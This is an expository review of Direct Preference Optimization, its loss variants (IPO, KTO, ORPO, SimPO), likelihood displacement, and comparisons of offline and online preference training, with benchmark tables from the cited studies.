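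Even when the model holds, a single comparison contains little information. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that a pair may consist of two good answers, two bad ones, or one of each. A sensible learner would imitate both good answers and avoid both bad ones, but DPO always raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Collecting more votes per pair helps only up to a point. An answer that is 5 points better wins 99.3% of comparisons and one that is 10 points better wins nearly all of them, so distinguishing a 5-point gap from a 10-point gap takes a great many votes.

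The second condition is that the pairs cover the answers the policy might give. If the toy dataset compares A, B and C thoroughly but never includes D, the loss only fixes how A, B and C share the probability not assigned to D, at 0.685, 0.189 and 0.126 of it. D can have a probability of 0.01 or 0.9 without changing the loss. In a real network, D's probability depends on how training on the other answers generalizes, and D might be a terrible answer. PPO would at least sample D once it became common, score it and penalize the policy's drift from the reference model, although the reward model's score could be wrong.

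Theory supports this worry. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and others that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the answers of every policy they might reach, while online methods need to cover only those of the best policy. The reference model also has to give every relevant answer some probability, because the implicit reward divides by that probability. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, but the implicit reward is unreliable for answers that the reference model almost never writes.

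Finally, the network must be able to represent the best policy, and training must find it. Viano and colleagues note that the derivation depends on the first condition. If the best policy is out of reach, PPO and DPO lead to different compromises, since PPO weights errors by how often the policy gives an answer and DPO weights them by how often the answer appears in the dataset. A network could therefore score well on DPO's loss by fitting answers in the dataset that it would rarely write, while remaining wrong about the answers it writes often.

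### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to turn the opening words of a film review into a positive review. A sentiment classifier supplied both the true reward and the preference pairs, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO gained the most reward at every KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's score. Since that version had the true reward, its shortfall must have come from the optimization, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

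The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, with human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project as the preference data. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choices are). PPO's results also worsened much more at higher temperatures.

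A four-point difference is small for a test with an AI judge, and the judge's instructions affected the results. When GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, it preferred DPO's 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under one that asked for concise summaries. Human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time, which is better evidence. The researchers also tested both models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time, so DPO's advantage extended beyond the kind of text it had trained on.

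For the third task, single-turn dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 conversations with human preferences. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred answers in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which is too slow for everyday use. This task did not provide a real comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model.

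Together, the experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could match or beat the PPO implementations available to the researchers. They could not show that DPO beats PPO at its best, which researchers later tested in direct comparisons.

### How DPO became the default in open models

Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, counts more than four months between the DPO paper and the first well-known models that used the method. Lambert says people needed that time to find data and settings that worked.

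Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, was the first of these successes. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by various models and graded by GPT-4. They took the best answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to make the task harder. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs and required no human labels.

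On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judges, Zephyr was slightly behind, at 90.6% against 92.7%. These scores probably overstate Zephyr's ability, because GPT-4 had also graded the data it was trained on. Zephyr remained weak at mathematics and coding.

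A month later came Tülu 2. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 models and found, to their surprise, that they worked without changes at 70 billion parameters:

| Tülu 2 70B | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| TydiQA, questions in many languages | 53.6 | 35.8 |

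DPO raised the scores GPT-4 gave to the model's answers but did little for measured knowledge or reasoning. The answers also became 40% longer, which may explain part of the higher scores, since GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The sharp drop in the TydiQA score resembles the alignment tax from training GPT-3 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that was mostly English and suggest mixing in other languages.

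Meta used DPO to train a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta chose SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for training) because reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale". According to *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. Meta's comparison is more informative than a small academic one because Meta had the resources to run PPO properly, but it describes one company's experience with its own data.

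Lambert, who used DPO for Zephyr and several generations of Tülu and Olmo models, estimates that it delivers "~80% or more" of the final performance while being far simpler and cheaper. This is a rule of thumb, but it explains why a team without OpenAI's engineers would choose DPO even if it believed PPO was somewhat better.

### What engineers could stop doing

DPO removed the parts of PPO that had needed the most care. It had no critic, so practitioners no longer had to decide how to initialize one, how long to train it before the policy, or how to set λ. They also had no scores from a separate reward model to rescale or whiten. DPO dropped the sampling loop, clipping, the controller that adjusted β, and the −1 score for unfinished answers as well. It kept two models in memory instead of four and trained only one of them.

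DPO kept the reference model and β, both now in the loss. Preference data mattered at least as much as before, because the policy learned only from that data.

A good SFT model also remained essential. Tunstall and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B with one pass over each dataset:

| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 |
| SFT only | 6.64 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 |
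| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 |

The model trained with DPO alone never learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. The third row shows that the rejected answers were useful, since imitating only the preferred ones made the model worse.

### What they had to learn

DPO needed unusually small updates. Zephyr's learning rate for DPO was one fortieth of its rate for SFT, and Ivison and colleagues call such a low rate "required" for stable training. Later papers mostly stayed close to it, among them *FocalPO* (2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

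| Source | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tunstall and colleagues | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *FocalPO*, Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A low learning rate probably matters because the loss rewards ever larger gaps, and training includes no fresh samples to show when the policy has begun to write badly. Zheng and colleagues had already trained PPO at a very low rate. DPO doesn't always need one, since Llama 3's rate was twenty times Zephyr's, but Meta had also changed the loss by adding a term that keeps the preferred answer likely and excluding formatting tokens, such as those that end an answer. These tokens appear in both answers of a pair, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once. Meta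 found that including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

Engineers also learned to make only a few passes over the data, though the evidence for a precise number is weak. After one pass of DPO, Zephyr already ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, a sign of overfitting, yet the best version had three passes of DPO after one of SFT. With more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training hurt performance. Tülu 2 also used three passes of DPO, while *FocalPO* used one. In Llama 3, DPO on short texts did not damage the model's handling of long ones, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* tentatively attributes this to DPO taking fewer steps than SFT.

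The hardest new question was where the paired answers should come from. In PPO the policy writes its own, but a DPO dataset may contain answers that the policy would never give, and learning to rank those may not improve the ones it does give. Rafailov and colleagues recommended using the model that wrote the pairs as the reference model. If that model wasn't available, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data. Zephyr was trained successfully without this step, on pairs from other models. Meta instead collected new comparisons in each of six rounds of training, mostly using answers from its latest models. This made the data resemble the current policy's answers again, but brought back some of the sampling that DPO had eliminated.

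## What did the variants of DPO change, and did the changes matter?

DPO's loss is so short that it is easy to try a different one, and many researchers did. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives, all dated 2024. Each of the best-known ones targets a particular weakness.

Most of the variants are easier to read with some shorthand. Here, h(y) is an answer's log ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the gap is h(y_w) − h(y_l), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. DPO's loss is then −log σ(β · gap).

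### IPO: a target for the gap

Suppose every annotator prefers A to B. The Bradley-Terry model can give A a 100% chance of winning only if A's reward is infinitely higher, and then no value of β keeps the policy near the reference model. Training therefore drives B's probability toward zero. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous.

IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

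loss = (gap − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 148 relative to the reference model. Training widens a gap of 3 and narrows a gap of 7 with equal strength, so unanimous votes can no longer drive the gap to infinity.

### KTO: labels without pairs

People often judge answers singly, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from such labels. Its name comes from the psychologists behind prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In the form that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, the loss for one answer is

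good answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(βh(y) − z))

bad answer: λ_U · (1 − σ(z − βh(y)))

Here z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on average. The weights λ_D and λ_U let an engineer compensate for an imbalanced dataset, such as one with far more good labels than bad ones.

The gradient from an answer is largest when βh(y) is near z and shrinks as βh(y) moves away from z in either direction. An answer whose label strongly contradicts the policy therefore has little effect on training, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the label is right and the example is hard.

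### ORPO and SimPO: no reference model

DPO has to run the reference model on every training pair. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drops it and merges preference training with SFT, so that a base model can become a chat model in one stage:

loss = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))

The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. In both terms, p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and the odds are p/(1 − p). If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67.

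SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model but keeps SFT as a separate stage. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO ranks answers by their ratio to the reference model, although the reference model plays no part when the trained policy writes. In their DPO run, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly still had a higher average log probability per token for the rejected answer. They put that average, written avg(y), directly into the loss:

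loss = −log σ(β · avg(y_w) − β · avg(y_l) − γ)

SimPO averages the log probability over tokens because the total depends on the answer's length. At −1 per token, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 200-token answer totals −200, even though their tokens are equally likely. The margin γ sets how far the preferred answer's score must exceed the other's. SimPO took about 20% less time to run than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory.

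SimPO's loss does not penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed reasonably close anyway, which they credit to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the models. They concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss can fall even while the preferred answer loses probability. Take a pair from the toy case in which A beats B, and suppose training changes the policy like this:

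| Answer | Reference | After training | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.29 |
| B (rejected) | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.79 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The gap is now 1.50, and at β = 1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. But A is less likely than before, and most of the lost probability has gone to C, a wrong answer. The expected reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

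In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, the SFT stage, or interference between many examples and tokens. To rule out interference, they used DPO to train each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability still fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Results were similar when they skipped SFT or replaced DPO with IPO.

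They attribute this to the two answers being too similar. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by taking the dot product of that vector and the model's internal state. In a made-up example, the first number in each vector stands for negativity and the second for plainness, so that No is (2, 1), Never is (3, 0) and Yes is (−2, 1). To favor No over Never, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of No minus Never, which is (−1, 1). That step changes No's score by −1, Never's by −3 and Yes's by +3. The gap between No and Never widens as intended, but the subtraction cancels most of what the two words share, and the remaining direction favors Yes.

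For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over each answer in a pair and measure how similar the two sums are. Pairs with high similarity contributed most to displacement in common preference datasets.

Several losses try to prevent the problem by protecting the preferred answer. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the gap:

λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)))

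The penalty is zero when the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used λ = 5, chosen by a search. In the table above, that value gives a penalty of 1.44, which nearly cancels the gap of 1.50 and leaves the loss at 0.66. ORPO adds an SFT term on the preferred answer for a similar purpose, as Meta did for Llama 3.

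Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to use preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. In this case, removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented the problem more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

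### Do the gains survive equal tuning?

The strongest claim of improvement came from Meng and colleagues, who compared SimPO with eight earlier losses. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own answers. These are win rates in percent after a correction for length:

| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
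|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

SimPO wins in every column. IPO, KTO and ORPO, all of them meant to improve on DPO, lose to it in every column.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, put eight losses through the same pipeline: SFT first, then preference training from the same SFT model. They searched at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and spent about 651 GPU-days. The columns below show GPT-4o's verdicts on Reddit summaries, win rates on Arena-Hard (500 technical prompts with GPT-4 as the judge) and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, all in percent:

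| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Four pointwise losses | 87.2–92.6 | 13.5–17.3 | 28.4–29.4 | 30.8–31.0 |

Preference training of any kind helped a great deal, but the choice among DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO mattered little. SimPO scored highest of the four on Arena-Hard, where scores are uncertain by about two points either way, and lowest on mathematics.

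The bottom row shows the clearest difference. DPO and the other three named losses are pairwise, which means they depend on the difference between two answers' scores. A pointwise loss raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training wastes capacity on shifting both scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their ranking. Pointwise training did clearly worse with Llama 8B and in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, but slightly worse or no worse on the easiest task and with the smaller models. The study did not test KTO, which also scores answers one at a time.

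ORPO did better without its most distinctive feature, one-stage training. In a test on Llama 8B, the original version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training with only ORPO's preference term raised this to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Adding a β parameter, which the original lacked, improved results further in the experiments that followed.

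Li repeated the comparison at several model sizes, training Qwen 2.5 chat models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Accuracy in percent was:

| Loss | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO goes from last to first. Li attributes part of the reversal to formatting, since the 7-billion-parameter SimPO model was especially good at giving answers in the format the test required. Formatting also makes the results at 3 billion parameters hard to interpret, because the untrained model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted any format and 10.7% when it required a specific one.

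Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with all 20 losses, using five random seeds for each. None of the 19 alternatives beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO came closest to a significant improvement, scoring 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, and DPO-Positive scored 53.6%. The five methods also tested on the harder MATH benchmark scored within about half a percentage point of each other.

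These results are weaker than they look. With five runs per loss function and a threshold strict enough for 19 comparisons, the test can easily miss a real gain of a few points. Because of a bug, changing the seed also didn't change the order of the training data, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions all five runs ended with the same final training loss. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods, including SFT, at this size, and their ranking stayed the same.

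SimPO's settings are a bigger problem. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. Dividing γ by β gives the required gap in average log probability between the preferred and rejected answers. With Li's values the gap is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens would have to be, on average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. With the same γ and a β of 2, they would have to be only 1.28 times as likely. SimPO's failure in small models may therefore be due more to this setting than to the method.

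### How a new loss can look better than it is

A β that works well for one loss can work very badly for another, and even DPO's usual value can be a poor choice for DPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, DPO worked best on Llama 8B with a β of 0.003, about one thirtieth of the usual 0.1. Someone who tuned a new loss carefully but left DPO at 0.1 would be comparing the new loss with a poorly tuned baseline.

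New losses also tend to add settings to tune. KTO has β and two weights, and SimPO has β and γ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that both benefit from the extra settings. Some of the benefit can be luck. If an engineer tries 20 equally good settings and each measured score has an independent random error of about one point, the highest score will be nearly two points above the true value. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes α-DPO, a blend of DPO and SimPO. The blend is meant to reduce sensitivity to β and γ, but it adds a third setting, α.

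AI judges also distort the results. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews evidence that they favor longer answers, answers from their own model family and whichever answer comes first. Meng and colleagues' results for a loss called CPO illustrate the preference for length. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. With Mistral's instruct model, CPO beat SimPO by 22.6% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which had no correction for length, but lost by 23.8% to 32.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with the correction.

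Small benchmarks make it easy to mistake noise for progress. MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Llama 3's instruct model scored 8.1 on it before preference training and 8.0 after SimPO, while its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.7%. A difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is almost no evidence about which loss is better.

### The case for real differences

Meng and colleagues answer several of these objections. They say that they tuned every baseline thoroughly and reported its best result. In the Llama 3 instruct test, SimPO's answers were not longer than DPO's. With Mistral's base model, removing the division by length cut SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5% to 11.9%, and setting γ to zero cut it to 16.8%, so both parts mattered. In public voting on the website Chatbot Arena, a SimPO-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranked 25th, while the original ranked 36th.

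The public votes are good evidence that the training worked because they don't depend on an AI judge. But they compare SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO trained on the same data. The test of SimPO's parts shows that SimPO needs them without showing that DPO lacks anything, since DPO's division by the reference model's probability already offsets some of the effect of length.

SimPO's advantage on chat benchmarks is probably real but smaller than first reported. Meng and colleagues measured a 7.5-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured a 2.5-point lead using the same two datasets and the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B. SimPO also had the top Arena-Hard score in their tests with Mistral 7B. It is a reasonable choice for training a chat model, especially when memory is short, but the mathematics results give no reason to prefer it for mathematical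 tasks.

### What was worth knowing afterwards

Changes to the data could matter more than changes to the loss. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on part of a human-labeled dataset, used it to label the other pairs, and weighted each pair by the model's confidence. A pair whose answers the model scored equally got a weight of 0, and one with a score difference of 1 got 0.46. With human labels for 20% of the data, this method beat ordinary DPO trained with human labels for all of the data. The weighting also improved results with IPO and with a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, so the benefit did not depend on one particular loss. Each result comes from a single run judged by a reward model, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

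Researchers are still publishing new losses. Liu and colleagues added PPO's clipping to DPO and KTO so that engineers could make more passes over a fixed dataset without the policy drifting too far. They tested this only on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and Li's reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is a reason to wait for larger tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the variants are valuable for the range of designs they opened up but did not make RLHF obsolete.

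The formulas were the least durable part of this work. Knowing ORPO's loss was of little use once SFT followed by a tuned DPO did as well, and a good β for SimPO is useless in DPO. The knowledge that lasted was a set of checks: how large a gap the loss requires, whether it uses probability per token or per answer, whether the preferred answer is becoming more likely, and whether the two answers differ in the way that matters. Song describes PPO, DPO and GRPO as ways of matching the policy's margins between answers to the margins in the data. If that is right, knowing how to choose informative comparisons remains useful even to someone who never trains with DPO again.

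## Does it matter whether the model trains on its own fresh answers?

DPO's variants changed what a model learns from a pair of answers, but not where the pair comes from. When researchers began comparing DPO with PPO directly in 2024, they had to work out whether differences in results came from the loss or from PPO's use of fresh answers.

### What a fixed dataset leaves undecided

As the four-answer example showed, if the preference pairs never include D, DPO's loss stays the same whatever probability the policy gives it. The damage can be large if D is wrong instead of correct. The policy answers correctly 68% of the time when D's probability is 0.01, but only 7% of the time when it is 0.9. Training on fresh samples would correct a probability of 0.9, because about ninety of the next hundred answers would be D, each with a reward of 0. At 0.01, D would appear too rarely for fresh samples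 to correct it much, but also too rarely to do much harm.

Raheja and Pochhi measure how well a dataset covers a policy's answers by averaging π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over those answers, where μ(y|x) is the answer's share of the dataset. Suppose D is again the correct answer, and the dataset contains 45% A, 30% B, 24% C and 1% D. The average is about 3 for the best policy at β = 1, which gives D about 15% of the time, and 100 for a policy that always gives D. An offline method needs both averages to be small, while an online method needs only the best policy's average to be small. If the dataset contains no D, both averages are infinite, and even an online method depends on the reward model scoring D accurately from what it learned about other answers.

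It is a little surprising that fresh answers help in RLHF, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO trains on, so a fresh answer adds no new human judgment. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where new trials receive true rewards and the advantage of online training is well established.

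### PPO against DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) described an even simpler case than the one with D. The reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. DPO can satisfy that pair while giving the third answer a probability of 0.9. PPO can't, because the KL penalty for an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite.

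They then compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming, and PPO won on all three. In the safety task, a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained with DPO gave safe answers 55% of the time. Fine-tuning the Alpaca model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised the figure to 72%. Four rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, although PPO's answers were more helpful.

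The most striking result was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems for which the model may write 1,000 programs each and submit ten. PPO with a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, DeepMind's earlier 41-billion-parameter system. Iterative DPO did worse than PPO in programming too. But on APPS, another set of programming problems, its training pairs came from the base model rather than the changing policy, so that result is poor evidence about DPO on fresh answers.

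Xu and colleagues credit PPO's strong results to normalized advantages, large batches, and a reference model updated slowly toward the current policy. Some PPO baselines in earlier papers may have been weak because they lacked these settings.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on the same preference data, and PPO came out ahead by 0.7 points on average. They also ranked four ingredients by how much each affected the results, from largest to smallest:

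| Ingredient | Largest gains |
|---|---|
| Better preference data | Up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness |
| PPO instead of DPO | Up to 2.5 points in mathematics, 1.2 in general tasks |
| Better reward model | Up to 5 points in mathematics, little elsewhere |
| More unlabeled prompts for PPO | Smallest overall |

Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, concluded in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that variants of the algorithm usually differ less than popular datasets do. A team with a month to spare would have done better to improve its preference comparisons than to get PPO running.

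Neither study can explain why PPO outperformed offline DPO, because PPO uses a different loss, trains on fresh answers and has a separate reward model, and neither study tested these differences separately.

### The same loss with fixed and fresh answers

Tang and colleagues varied only the sampling, using IPO's squared loss and policies of 770 million parameters throughout. Offline runs took their pairs from a dataset. In online runs, the policy generated two answers to each prompt and a preference model chose the better one.

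The experiment used an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons as its standard of quality, treating the model's choices as correct. The offline runs learned from those choices directly, while the online runs relied on a 770-million-parameter model trained to imitate them. The offline runs were also tuned over learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, whereas the online runs used one group of settings. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a narrower one for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. It also generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

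To test the obvious explanation, coverage, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. Although this policy saw the same answers and labels as the online one, it did little better than a policy trained offline in the ordinary way. The order probably matters because late pairs contain answers that only a well-trained policy would write, and a policy early in training learns little from ranking them. Performance held steady with light shuffling but dropped sharply with more, which suggests that answers can be slightly out of date without doing harm.

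Better answers didn't close the gap either. When both answers in each pair came from a finished online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the answers were far better than anything the SFT model wrote. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better. In an offline dataset, it seems more important for the answers to resemble the starting policy's own than to be excellent.

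When used to judge the original pairs, the policies trained offline ranked 60% to 70% correctly. The online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. Among offline runs, ranking accuracy correlated little with answer quality. Engineers who track ranking accuracy during DPO therefore learn little about whether the model is improving, although the metric takes little compute. Likelihood displacement occurred in every experiment, and the preferred answers lost the most probability in the offline runs.

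Coverage does matter somewhat, however. On the Chatbot Arena data, the shuffled pairs came close to matching online training. They also matched it when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better of two answers. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters. All of these were T5 models, already old in 2024, so the exact size of the gap may be different for newer models.

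### When fresh answers are worth their cost

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of training on fresh answers depends on how often the reference model already gives good ones. If it often does, a fixed dataset contains plenty of them, but if it rarely does, the policy has to move toward answers that the dataset barely covers.

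They tested this with artificial rewards for length. When the reward favored the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster with fresher samples. When it favored answers of about average length, freshness made almost no difference. In a third test, they cut short most of the answers in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's answers. The advantage of fresh samples was even larger in that test. The pattern also held with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model of human preferences, though with two simpler algorithms instead of PPO.

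An answer can become off-policy because the model trains on it late or trains on it repeatedly, and PPO handled repetition better. In the short-answer task, PPO learned more slowly when it waited too long before its single use of each answer. Taking eight gradient steps on each answer worked about as well as taking one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to PPO's clipping. A method that imitated the best samples improved with two steps per answer, but too many steps hurt it.

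They also ran DPO on fresh answers. For each prompt, the policy wrote several answers, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. This beat both offline DPO and PPO in the two tasks where good answers were rare, and all the methods did about equally well where such answers were common. Xu and colleagues found the opposite in programming. Length is very easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't establish that DPO is the better algorithm, but it does show that DPO can benefit from fresh answers as PPO does.

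The results also help explain why Zephyr succeeded with a fixed dataset. In a similar setup, Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of the preferred answers instead of lowering it. They attribute this to a large enough model and to pairs whose answers differ clearly, such as one by GPT-4 and one by GPT-3.5.

### Between offline and online

In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt; people, a reward model, or a verifier label them; and DPO trains on the new pairs. With one round this is offline DPO, and with a new round before every gradient step it is fully online. Raheja and Pochhi describe a compromise called HyPO, which keeps the fixed pairs for the DPO loss and samples fresh answers only to measure the KL penalty, so those answers need no labels.

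In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how many gradient steps the model took between rounds of sampling. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the final answers, and separately on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the answers. Each DPO pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one for mathematics, and the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for user requests. They also trained the model with GRPO, which uses fresh answers as PPO does but has no critic.

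The first two columns show accuracy in percent. The last two show scores from a version of GPT-4 acting as the judge, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
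| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new answers every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, new answers every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval 2. Both runs used the model's own answers, but the offline run's were written before training began. It therefore did worse because its answers went out of date, not because they were in another model's style.

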